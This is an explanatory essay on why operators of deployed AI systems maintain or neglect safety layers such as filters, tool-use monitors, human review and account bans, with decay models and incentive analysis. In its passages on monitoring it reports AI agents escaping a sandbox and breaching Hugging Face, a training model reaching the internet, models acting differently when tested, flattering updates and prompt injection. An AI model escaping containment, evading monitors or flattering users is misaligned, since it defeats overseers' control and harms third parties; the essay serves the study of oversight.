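# Incentives for operators to maintain deployed AI safety systems

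## What upkeep means and who owes it

An AI system that serves the public runs inside a set of safety layers, which are technical or human measures that prevent, detect or limit harm from a deployed model. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for malware, a program that monitors the model's tool use, and an engineer who responds to alarms at night. These layers become less effective at different rates when nobody updates them. Upkeep is the recurring work of testing, updating, staffing and repairing them after launch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows an international standard in counting ongoing repairs, updates and support as part of managing risk after deployment. European law already imposes monitoring duties on some providers.

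The operator is the company or public body that runs a deployed AI system and can maintain, change, switch off or neglect its safety layers. Outsiders can rarely see which of these the operator is doing, so whether upkeep happens depends heavily on the operator's incentives. Road agencies, water utilities and pollution inspectors knew this problem long before AI companies did.

### The layers of one chatbot

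One example is a general-purpose chatbot that can search the web and run code, is open to anyone with an account, and belongs to the company that trained the model. Anthropic and OpenAI, which run Claude and ChatGPT, have published enough about their own arrangements to supply the details.

An input filter first checks every message for attempts at misuse. It is usually a classifier, a machine-learning model that sorts content into categories. An output filter checks the reply in the same way to catch unsafe text before the user sees it, according to BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes filters that are themselves Claude models. Several run at once alongside the conversation, each looking for one kind of violation. If a filter flags a user who seems to be producing spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to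 the model's prompt to steer the reply. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply altogether. Engineers build and tune these filters, and policy staff decide what counts as a violation.

Filters check text, but a chatbot that can run code may do harm through a series of actions, none of them alarming on its own. A separate monitor therefore checks its tool use. The fullest public account covers OpenAI's research systems and its Astra model, and ordinary ChatGPT traffic may get lighter monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes small classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or word fragment. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or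 attempts to bypass the safeguards.

Someone has to respond when a monitor raises an alert. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The on-call team can respond much faster. In September 2026, a model in training found a misconfiguration that let it reach the live internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

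Account bans are the slowest layer. Enforcement staff at Anthropic look for patterns of violation across conversations, then warn the user or close the account. Threat analysts look for unusual spikes in activity and follow hacker forums for methods that the filters miss. A ban does little if the same person can register again, so this layer also needs checks against fraudulent sign-ups.

Engineers stack the layers because each one lets some attacks through, a strategy they call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites developers' own figures showing that prompt injection, an attack that feeds a model crafted instructions to get round its safeguards, still succeeds about half the time when attackers get ten tries. But different teams maintain different layers, so one layer can fall into disrepair while the service as a whole still appears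 well guarded.

### Developers, operators and supervisors

In the example, one company is both the developer, because it trained the model, and the operator, because it runs the service. Different organizations hold these roles whenever a firm or an agency builds a service on a model it rents.

Public bodies can be operators too. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, reported for CNN that OpenAI was opening a cyber-defence programme to vetted government offices, from federal to local, and giving them versions of its models with fewer guardrails. Offices that use these versions have to rely more on their own access limits and reviewers.

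A public body acts as supervisor when it oversees someone else's system. Pennsylvania's attorney general took that role in August 2026, when he joined a 15-state coalition demanding transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The month before, OpenAI agents had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A state can hold both roles when some of its offices use a company's models while its attorney general pursues the company over safety.

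### The same chatbot on a rented model

Suppose a city housing office rents the chatbot's model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and offers residents an assistant that answers questions and looks up their applications. The housing office is now the operator. OpenAI's business terms make such a customer responsible for all activities under its account. Its services agreement also forbids customers from bypassing protective measures or safety mitigations.

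The developer's automated checks still run on each request. Much of the rest moves to the housing office:

- For filtering, Anthropic offers customers a free set of additional filters, but Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* tells them to get in touch if they want these switched on.
- For tool use, only the housing office decides which records the assistant can open. Anthropic, in *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, advises builders to grant the narrowest permissions that will do, to run tools in a sandbox, and to have a small classifier screen whatever a tool returns before the main model acts on it.
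- For human review, Anthropic suggests that the customer set up its own team to look at flagged prompts.
- For bans, the same guidance has the customer warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders among its users.

Nearly all of this is advice, though a customer who breaks the terms may lose access to the model. OpenAI's developer documentation recommends but does not require the identifiers that would let a developer trace abuse to one resident. Without them, the developer can only act against the whole housing office or leave the office to deal with the abuse.

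When the developer and the customer share upkeep duties, each may have only part of the information needed. Some business customers choose an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or replies after processing a request. For them, OpenAI has previewed a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a limited signal naming the type of activity, without the content. The customer can then investigate in its own records, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). This improves privacy, but OpenAI can't see the conversation behind an alert, and the customer may have nobody whose job is to read it.

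People disagree about who should be accountable for such a system. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected views on the question for *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). The case for holding developers accountable is that they make the critical early decisions and know things about the model that nobody downstream can know. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on operators because they decide how an algorithm affects people in practice. NTIA concluded that both should be accountable according to their roles, with information about intended uses passing down the value chain and information about actual effects passing back up.

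A workable rule is that whoever can alter a layer owes its upkeep. The developer is responsible for the model's trained refusals, the filters on its own servers and the enforcement of its terms against customers. The housing office is responsible for the permissions, the reviewers and the suspension of abusive users. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) divides the work similarly, assigning access limits and human review to implementing agencies and product owners, and monitoring for misuse and drift (a gradual change in how the system behaves) to operators and governance teams. The rule works badly where a layer that one party controls depends on information from the other, and user identifiers are the clearest example.

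### Why upkeep is harder to sustain than construction

A company builds a filter once but pays to run it for as long as the filter is in use. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI said its expanded monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors. Inference is the computation a model performs when it runs. A spokesperson linked the figure to internal research, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of monitoring a public chatbot. It does show that the cost of monitoring rises with use, because each run of the model adds more computation to monitor.

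Upkeep also means paying people. In a 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic mentions staff who manually vet each user exempt from certain filters, rewards for outsiders who report ways past its defences, and contractors who search forums and black markets for leaked credentials and new attack methods. Anthropic's older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, also lists regular audits of the classifiers and constant adjustment of the thresholds that trigger a review.

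Attackers are also improving their methods. Bengio and colleagues report some evidence that defeating safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to developing and maintaining them. Their example is data poisoning, where as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model. Because this attack targets training, it provides little evidence about the cost of keeping an input filter current.

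Successful upkeep is hard to see, because a month without incidents may mean that the filters worked, that nobody attacked, or that the monitor has stopped detecting problems. A manager defending next year's budget cannot tell which from the incident count, but can find out through deliberate testing. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. This is useful evidence but a weak guide to the next incident, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like.

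Such a test measures the technical state of the system, meaning how well its safety layers work now, as opposed to at launch or on paper. Outsiders usually have to rely on the documentation. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported on their AI risk management, in which few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes.

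The savings from neglect also come before the harm. An operator that stops updating a filter saves money at once, and the filter keeps blocking older attacks. The harm comes when somebody finds the gap, perhaps after the responsible manager has left, and it may fall on people with no connection to the operator. Hugging Face, for example, had no say over OpenAI's sandbox or its monitoring.

### Who benefits from upkeep

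A distributed public good is a benefit spread over many people, none of whom can be excluded from it and each of whom has little reason to pay for it or check it. Part of AI safety upkeep fits this definition. When a filter stops a user from writing malware, it protects everyone whose computer the malware might have reached. These people do not know they were protected, they pay the operator nothing, and the operator could not withhold the protection from them. The operator's paying customers bear the burden of the filter, which uses extra computing and occasionally refuses an innocent request. Anthropic says its engineers have to limit both.

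Other upkeep privately benefits the operator or its customers. Screening tool outputs protects a customer against hidden instructions on a web page that would make the assistant leak the customer's files. In October 2025, OpenAI described routing ChatGPT conversations that show acute distress to more deliberate models, which serves the users in those conversations. Blocking fraudulent accounts keeps people from using the operator's servers without paying. Operators have ordinary commercial reasons to maintain these safeguards, because the people they protect can complain or leave.

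Many safety layers protect both the operator's customers and strangers. A tool monitor, for example, may stop an agent from deleting its own user's database and from attacking a stranger's server. Upkeep that customers pay for then protects strangers too, but only as far as the two risks overlap. An operator that tunes the monitor to customers' complaints will receive many about deleted databases and almost none about attacks on strangers' servers. Whether a given operator gains financially from upkeep depends on its costs and its exposure to claims.

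Rivalry between operators makes the public part harder to supply. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek trade press, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026 and used the time for safety and security work. The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It was arguing for common standards at the time, so it had reason to stress the disadvantage. The pause also concerned models in development rather than deployed ones. Still, an operator deciding how much to spend on a deployed filter is in the same position, since it bears the whole expense and cannot see what its competitors spend.

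### The routes to accountability

There are five ways to hold an operator accountable for upkeep. All of them depend on visibility, which is how much outsiders can learn from an observed outcome about the effort or competence of whoever is responsible. Each requires a different thing to be visible.

- Customers can leave, or can write upkeep into a contract. They must be able to observe, while they still have a choice, which of two services keeps its layers in better order.
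- Voters can remove the officials behind a careless public operator or a lax supervisor. They must be able to observe which officials were responsible and whether the outcome reflects their work or their luck.
- Liability makes an operator compensate its victims, and insurance turns that risk into a premium. A court must be able to trace the harm to a lapse by a particular operator, and an insurer must be able to observe the technical state before it sets the price.
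- Inspection brings in an assessor, an outside person or body that examines the technical state and reports on it. The assessor must be able to observe the layers at work, along with the logs, the test results and the staff behind them.
- Law lets an authority penalise the breach of a duty whether or not a victim sues. The authority must be able to observe what the operator did and compare it with what the duty required.

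Inspection can involve interviewing the people who deploy a model. The interview guide in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has assessors ask them how they monitor the model's performance and how they know when to update it or roll it back. Interviews alone would not reveal that a monitor has stopped detecting problems. OpenAI has since agreed to go further, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It promised Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to monitoring systems, source code and the engineers responsible, as each assessment requires, and the chance to observe how safeguards perform over longer periods.

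Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that state attorneys general would sharply increase enforcement against chatbot companies in 2026. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that its attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". California and the 15-state coalition acted after the breach became public, and a public breach is far easier to observe than a filter that has slowly stopped working.

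## Listing the safety layers and how fast each decays

To keep its safety layers working, an operator first needs to list them and give each one an owner (one named person responsible for its upkeep), a test of whether it still works, and a schedule for running that test. Companies' public descriptions of their safety work are too general to serve as this list. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) divides the work into stages: model design and pre-training, post-training and alignment, evaluations before release, and monitoring and improvement afterwards. Each stage is too broad for one person to own or one test to cover.

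For the housing office that rents a chatbot's model, part of the inventory might look like this. The intervals are illustrative.

| Layer | Owner | Test | Regular schedule | Events that call for an extra test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Developer's safeguards lead | Share of fresh test attacks that the filters catch | Monthly | Model update; report of a new attack method |
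| Access to residents' records | Housing office's IT lead | Whether a test account can open someone else's file | Quarterly | New database or tool |
| Screening of tool results | Housing office's software lead | Share of planted instructions that the screen catches | Monthly | Change in any connected software |
| Human review | Housing office's service manager | Time from a planted alert to a person's response | Monthly, at varying hours | Staff departure; budget cut; jump in alerts |
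| Suspension of abusive accounts | Housing office's service manager | Whether a suspended test user can get back in | Quarterly | Change in the sign-up system |

The tests take the most thought, because they have to represent the ways people might misuse the service. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most organisations do not list those ways systematically. It adds that a model's potential for misuse depends on how people prompt it, which tools it has and which systems use its output. The housing office therefore can't just copy the developer's list, since the developer may not know that this assistant can open application files.

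### What makes a layer decay

A filter recognises the kinds of attack its engineers knew about when they last updated it, while attackers keep looking for new ones. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. To measure how fast a filter decays, which this count doesn't do, an operator would have to track its catch rate against current attacks month after month. No operator seems to have published such figures.

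Developers also replace the model behind the filters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that today's deployed language models do not learn from their conversations. Their weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, stay fixed, so a safety test remains valid until the next update. But the weights that produce a model's refusals also produce its other abilities, and training that improves one can damage the other. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model too ready to flatter and agree with users. That case shows an update can do harm, but it doesn't establish a typical rate.

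If a model kept learning after deployment, the results of every test would gradually go out of date. The Oxford Martin article gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant whose users object, often with good reason, when it refuses a request, until it learns to refuse too little. In the article's view, frontier models that keep learning are still some way off.

Changes in connected software can weaken a safety layer even if nobody touches the layer itself. For example, someone may give the housing assistant access to a payments database, leaving it with broader permissions than it had a few months earlier. In September 2026, a misconfiguration let an OpenAI model in training reach the live internet. This was a similar kind of failure, but the misconfiguration may have been there from the start, which would make it a construction fault rather than decay. Nobody appears to have measured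 how often changes in connected software weaken a safety layer.

Evidence on how staffing and budgets affect safety layers is indirect. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), 34 percent of respondents named a lack of budget or resources as an obstacle to governing AI, and 45 percent named pressure to prioritize speed to market (56 percent among technical leaders). These answers concern governance in general and don't identify any layer that weakened after its engineers moved to another project. Documented cases with before-and-after measurements are hard to find, partly because usually only the operator has the data.

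A monitor can also become less effective as models become more capable. A more capable model may reach a goal by routes that the monitor's designers did not foresee, or behave more cautiously when it recognises a test. OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company has since expanded it. However, a weak monitor might have missed less capable agents too. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would have to run one unchanged monitor against successive models, and there is no settled figure from such tests.

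Finally, people start using a system in ways its designers did not test. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of change in the data that reaches a medical AI system. The paper does not cover language models, but the same distinctions apply to a misuse filter because it is a classifier. Here, *x* is a message and *y* is its correct label, harmful or harmless.

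- In covariate shift, the distribution of messages, p(*x*), changes while the correct label for any given message, p(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Residents might begin writing in a language that was rare in the filter's training data.
- In label shift, the proportion of harmful messages, p(*y*), changes while harmful messages look the same as before. The filter still catches the same share of them, but if they become ten times as common then ten times as many get through, and the reviewers receive far more alerts.
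- In concept drift, the messages look the same but their correct labels change, so p(*y*|*x*) is different. A harmless product name might become a code word for something illegal.

Each kind of change requires a different repair. More reviewers would help with label shift, but a filter that was never trained on a code word needs new training data. Long conversations are the clearest public case of use going beyond what a safeguard handles well.

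### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

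The safeguard was less reliable in long conversations all along, and OpenAI said it learned of this weakness over time. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so this is not decay over months. The safeguard could have passed a monthly test every time if the test used only short exchanges.

A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* previewed 120 days of work, including parental controls and the routing of sensitive conversations to more deliberate models. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* then reported that OpenAI had put the routing in place, widened access to crisis hotlines, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In *Our commitment to community safety*, the company said it had also improved ChatGPT's recognition of warning signs that emerge only across many messages.

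In May 2026, OpenAI described a further measure, safety summaries, which give the model the important safety context from a user's conversations. The summaries improved safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others and by 39 percent in cases involving suicide and self-harm. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, so they seem to do little harm to quality.

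These are the company's own tests, and readers cannot tell from a 52 percent improvement alone how many responses are still unsafe. The tests also cover only one model, so its successor needs a new test. OpenAI still calls recognizing risks that emerge over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

### How fast a filter can decay

Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of a class of attacks at launch and loses 5 percent of its remaining catch rate each month. The rate of loss is invented because no measured rate is available. The catch rate after *n* months is 0.95 × 0.95ⁿ, which is about 90 percent after one month, 81 percent after three and 70 percent after six.

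In half a year, the share of attacks that the filter misses rises from 5 percent to 30 percent. A manager who tracks the catch rate sees it fall by about a quarter, but six times as many attacks now get through to the people the filter protects.

We can estimate how much retesting would help by assuming that 100 attacks of this class arrive each month, that the catch rate changes only at the start of each month, and that each retest leads to a repair that restores the catch rate to 95 percent.

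| Retest and repair | Attacks missed in a year |
|---|---|
| Never | 327 |
| Every six months | 193 |
| Every three months | 116 |
| Every month | 60 |

Retesting every six months means one repair during the year, which prevents more than 130 misses. Moving to a quarterly schedule adds two repairs, which prevent nearly 40 misses each. Moving from quarterly to monthly adds eight more, which prevent about seven each. Whether those eight are worth paying for depends on the cost of a repair and the harm a missed attack does.

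The test has to be good enough to detect the drop in performance. Dolin and colleagues treat monitoring as a statistical test. The operator chooses τ, the largest drop it will tolerate, and compares performance at launch, M₀, with performance now, M₁. The operator starts by assuming that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ and rejects this only if the measured drop exceeds τ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

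In the filter example, if τ is zero and the launch rate is known, an operator that accepts false alarms in at most 5% of tests needs about 200 test attacks for an 80% chance of detecting one month's decay. Detecting six months' decay takes only about 15. Small tests can therefore reveal a badly neglected filter, but they are not enough to keep a good filter well maintained.

Dolin and colleagues point out that after deployment the correct labels are often late, expensive or missing. Planted attacks avoid this difficulty because the operator knows which messages are attacks. But the operator must keep adding new ones, because an unchanged filter will always give much the same result on the same attacks. With a fixed test set, every report would show the filter catching 95 percent of attacks, even as real attackers changed their methods.

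### Retesting by the calendar and after events

Testing on fixed dates works when a safety layer decays steadily, but it can leave a sudden drop unrepaired for months. Suppose the operator tests and repairs the filter on 1 January and 1 July, and a model update on 1 February immediately cuts its catch rate to 60 percent. If the filter keeps losing 5 percent of its current catch rate each month, it misses about 234 of the 600 attacks that arrive between the two tests. If the operator also retests on the day of the update and restores the catch rate to 95 percent, the filter misses about 75.

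Event-based retesting works for causes of decay that occur at a known time, such as a new model version, a new database connection or the departure of the only engineer who understands a monitor. It works poorly for attackers' progress and slow changes in use, because no one announces them. The operator also decides what counts as an event, and a team in a hurry may be tempted to call a large update minor to avoid retesting. Listing the triggers in the inventory beforehand makes this harder.

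Testing on a fixed schedule requires no such judgement, but staff can prepare for a test whose date they know, and the schedule can be too slow. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A first check scheduled a year after authorisation would have been too late for those. Recalls are an imperfect guide to decay, since a device may have been faulty from the beginning, but they support testing more often just after launch.

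Operators can combine both approaches by letting a measurement trigger the test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which are limits on how far a deployed model may move from its tested state, with an automatic re-evaluation when it crosses them. The proposal is for models that learn in service, and the Initiative acknowledges that nobody has fully developed it. A simpler version is possible for a fixed model. The housing office could retest whenever the typical conversation becomes 50% longer than those in the last test, or when messages in a new language exceed a set share of the total.

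### AI safety debt

Safety gaps accumulate when an operator skips tests and repairs. *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, defines AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. The paper argues that this debt is growing quickly in frontier systems. Developers racing for near-term capabilities often adopt safety measures that will not scale to more advanced and less transparent models.

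The term extends "technical debt", software engineers' name for the extra work a shortcut causes later. A team that copies a block of code instead of reorganising it may save a day but lose an hour on every future change. The postponed day of work is the principal, and the lost hours are the interest.

*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 types of technical debt in AI systems, which it connected to six safety hazards and twelve security vulnerabilities. Many of the debts are latent, meaning nobody notices them until performance drops or the system fails. Safety layers are similar, since a filter that misses 30 percent of attacks looks the same from outside as one that misses 5 percent.

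The position paper identifies four reasons safety debt is harder to manage: capabilities and contexts shift unpredictably, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, the harm falls largely on third parties, and adversaries or AI systems may deliberately exploit the gaps. The harm to third parties matters most for incentives. A software team with bad code has a reason to clean it up because the code makes the team's own work slow and frustrating, whereas much of the harm from a decayed malware filter falls on strangers. Safety debt can also grow without anyone taking a shortcut. The filter in the example was good at launch and declined because the attacks changed.

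Engineers can measure it for a single layer that has an agreed standard. The filter, for example, is 25 percentage points below its launch rate, and its engineers can estimate the weeks of work needed to restore it. A total for the whole system is much more doubtful, because no one can estimate the work needed to close a gap that no one knows how to close, and people who disagree about acceptable risk will disagree about which safety approach the system needs. The 31 types don't help, because they are kinds of problem that researchers have described, not a measure of how common or expensive each one is. A list of overdue tests and unrepaired faults, with the age of each, is more useful to an operator than a total.

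### How many operators monitor at all

Williams and Scurrell cite two widely circulated figures to argue that monitoring has not kept pace with deployment. The first is that fewer than half of organisations monitor their AI systems in production, and the second is that only 9 percent of AI medical devices have a surveillance plan.

The first figure comes from a Gradient Flow survey of 351 people, conducted between February and May 2025. Most of the analysis covers the 316 respondents whose organisations were at least assessing generative AI. Of these, 48 percent reported monitoring production systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. The survey recruited people largely through newsletters and online advertising, so the respondents are not a representative sample of organisations. Pacific AI, the company behind one of the newsletters, sponsored the survey. Only 30 percent of organisations had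 generative AI in production, so some of those that reported no monitoring may have had nothing to monitor.

The share of small companies that monitor their systems is lower, but Gradient Flow gives it as 9 percent in its list of key findings and 29 percent in its conclusion. Williams and Scurrell repeat the 9 percent figure. IoT For All, a trade website, reversed the main result and reported that 48 percent of organisations do not monitor their systems.

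TechTarget's *AI governance gaps slow deployment despite rising investments* (2025) gives a more favourable picture. It summarises a survey of more than 300 AI practitioners, of whom 30 percent lacked formal drift monitoring. If the rest had it, about 70 percent were monitoring drift, though a firm can do that carefully and never look for misuse. Both surveys suggest that many organisations do not monitor their systems, but that nobody knows the share precisely.

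The medical figure changed meaning as it was repeated. Williams and Scurrell took it from Dolin and colleagues, who wrote that 9 percent of FDA-registered AI tools "include a post-deployment surveillance plan". The likely origin is *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024). They read the public approval summaries of 692 devices and found that 62, or 9 percent, included a prospective study for post-market surveillance. The figure measures only what those summaries contain, and a manufacturer could have a surveillance plan that its summary omits, or could describe a study and never carry it out.

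*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 16.7 percent of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 reported a predetermined change control plan. In such a plan, the manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it expects to make to the model and how it will test them. This is a regulated form of event-based retesting. The earlier 9 percent figure covers a different kind of plan, so the higher number is not evidence that surveillance improved.

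When monitoring is limited, good safety records are also hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of adverse events for 5.2 percent of the devices cleared up to July 2023 and recalls for 5.8 percent. Both rates were lower than those for other devices cleared by the same route. The AI devices may have been safer, or fewer people may have been checking whether they still worked.

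## Working out whether upkeep pays the operator

An operator that considers only its own money will pay for a month of upkeep if it costs less than the payouts the operator can expect to avoid. In symbols:

*c* < Δ*p* × *t* × min(*H*, *A*)

Here *c* is the monthly cost of upkeep, Δ*p* is the added chance of a serious incident in a month of neglect, and *t* is the chance that someone traces the harm to the operator. *H* is the harm measured in money, *A* is the most that anyone can make the operator pay, and min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the two.

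Suppose, using invented numbers, that upkeep costs $0.5m a month and neglect adds one percentage point to the monthly chance of an incident that does $400m of harm. Victims can trace the harm to the operator 25% of the time, and the operator can pay at most $100m. On average, upkeep saves society 0.01 × $400m, or $4m a month. It saves the operator only 0.01 × 0.25 × $100m, or $0.25m a month, which is half of what upkeep costs, so the operator neglects its safety layers.

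| Change to the example | Payouts avoided per month | Does upkeep at $0.5m pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25m | No |
| *t* rises to 60% | $0.60m | Yes |
| *A* rises to $250m | $0.63m | Yes |
| *t* rises to 40% and *A* to $150m | $0.60m | Yes |
| *H* rises to $4bn | $0.25m | No |

If only one of *t* and *A* changes, upkeep pays the operator only when *t* exceeds 50% or *A* exceeds $200m. Making the system ten times as dangerous has no effect, because the operator already stands to lose everything it can pay.

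The term that most limits the incentive depends on the operator. A large developer can pay for most single incidents, so its incentive depends mainly on *t*. If its *A* is above $400m, upkeep would save it $1m a month in payouts. It would therefore pay for upkeep costing $0.5m a month but not $2m, although society would still gain at the higher price. A start-up that rents a model may have so little money that tracing every incident to it would hardly change its behaviour.

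Fines, lost customers and private benefits such as keeping customers' own files safe all add to the right-hand side of the condition. The operator also has to estimate Δ*p*, the risk added by neglect, for itself. If it has never tested its filter, it may believe that Δ*p* is almost zero.

### Teams rewarded for growth, speed and few refusals

The condition treats the operator as one person with one budget. In practice, engineers and managers decide each week how much time to give to upkeep, and they have their own pay and promotion to think about.

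Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled an employee who divides attention among several tasks in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They mostly assume that how burdensome the employee finds the work depends only on total effort, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. Suppose a team's pay is β + α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂, where β is a fixed salary, *x*₁ measures growth, *x*₂ measures upkeep, and α₁ and α₂ are the bonus rates. If an hour's work adds equally to either measure, the team will do both tasks only when α₁ equals α₂, and will spend all its hours on growth if α₁ is even slightly higher.

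The company could raise α₂ to match, but measures of upkeep are noisy. A team that looks after its filter well may still have a bad month because somebody invents a new attack. In the model, employees dislike this risk, and the company has to compensate them by ½*r*σ₂²α₂², where *r* is their aversion to risk and σ₂² is the variance of the error in measuring upkeep. The larger the error, the more expensive the upkeep bonus. Without a usable measure, α₂ has to be zero, and any bonus for growth then pulls people away from upkeep.

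Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the company can measure one task well, but only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Their closest case to upkeep is a worker who both produces goods and looks after the machine that makes them. Paying by the piece may lead the worker to abuse the machine, so an employer that owns the machine should keep the incentive for output weak.

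When a chatbot team is rewarded for growth, speed and low refusal rates, its work maintaining safety systems goes unmeasured. An afternoon spent writing new test attacks delays a release and improves none of the three measures. Rewarding low refusal rates does more direct damage, because it encourages the team to loosen its filter's threshold. Doing so might cut refusals from 2 percent of requests to 1 percent, and the team's dashboard would show that improvement the next day but not the additional attacks that get through.

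A company can give upkeep to separate people on fixed salaries, since Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. In their model, restrictions can also replace bonuses where performance is hard to measure, so the company can forbid the growth team to change filter thresholds. But the upkeep staff still need a budget, and if the executive who sets it earns a bonus for growth, that executive has a reason to underfund them.

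Planted attacks make upkeep easier to measure, and so easier to reward, but people may focus on passing the test instead of maintaining the system. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to a state exam to improve her own performance rating. If an operator pays for a high catch rate, someone outside the maintenance team should write the attacks.

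The paper's supporting evidence comes from other industries. Electronics companies, for example, tend to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents when parts of the job are hard to measure. This fits the theory but does not show how strongly bonuses affect upkeep inside an AI company.

### Managers who move on

Neglect costs little at first, so the case for upkeep depends partly on how long a manager expects to stay in the job. In this example, the filter decays as in the previous section unless it is maintained, and each extra percentage point of missed attacks adds 0.1 percentage points to that month's chance of a serious incident. Upkeep costs $0.5m a month and keeps the filter at its launch rate, while *t* and *A* stay at 25% and $100m.

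| Months of neglect | Upkeep cost saved | Expected payouts added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5m | $0.7m |
| 6 | $3.0m | $2.3m |
| 9 | $4.5m | $4.7m |
| 12 | $6.0m | $7.8m |

The company would do better over a year to maintain the filter, but a manager who expects a new post in six months would do better to neglect it and leave a successor with a filter that catches 70 percent of attacks. The gap between their interests is probably larger in practice, because victims take time to discover harm and bring claims, so the payouts may come years after the savings.

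Company accounts are unlikely to reveal the decline. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that most accounting systems write down assets on a fixed schedule based on their original cost, so a decayed filter would have the same book value as a well-kept one of the same age. An operator can reduce the problem by testing its safety layers whenever the responsible manager changes and holding back part of the outgoing manager's bonus until the results are in. The successor has good reason to want the test, to avoid being blamed for earlier neglect.

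### Operators that cannot pay for the harm

An operator is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions in losses, but the utility can lose only what it has. It may therefore build a plant it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

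*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) uses a condition close to the one above. Let *x* be spending on care and *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident. Society is best off when *x* + *p*(*x*)*H* is as small as possible, but the operator minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*). Whenever the operator's assets *A* are less than the harm *H*, it spends too little on care, and the fewer assets it has, the less it spends.

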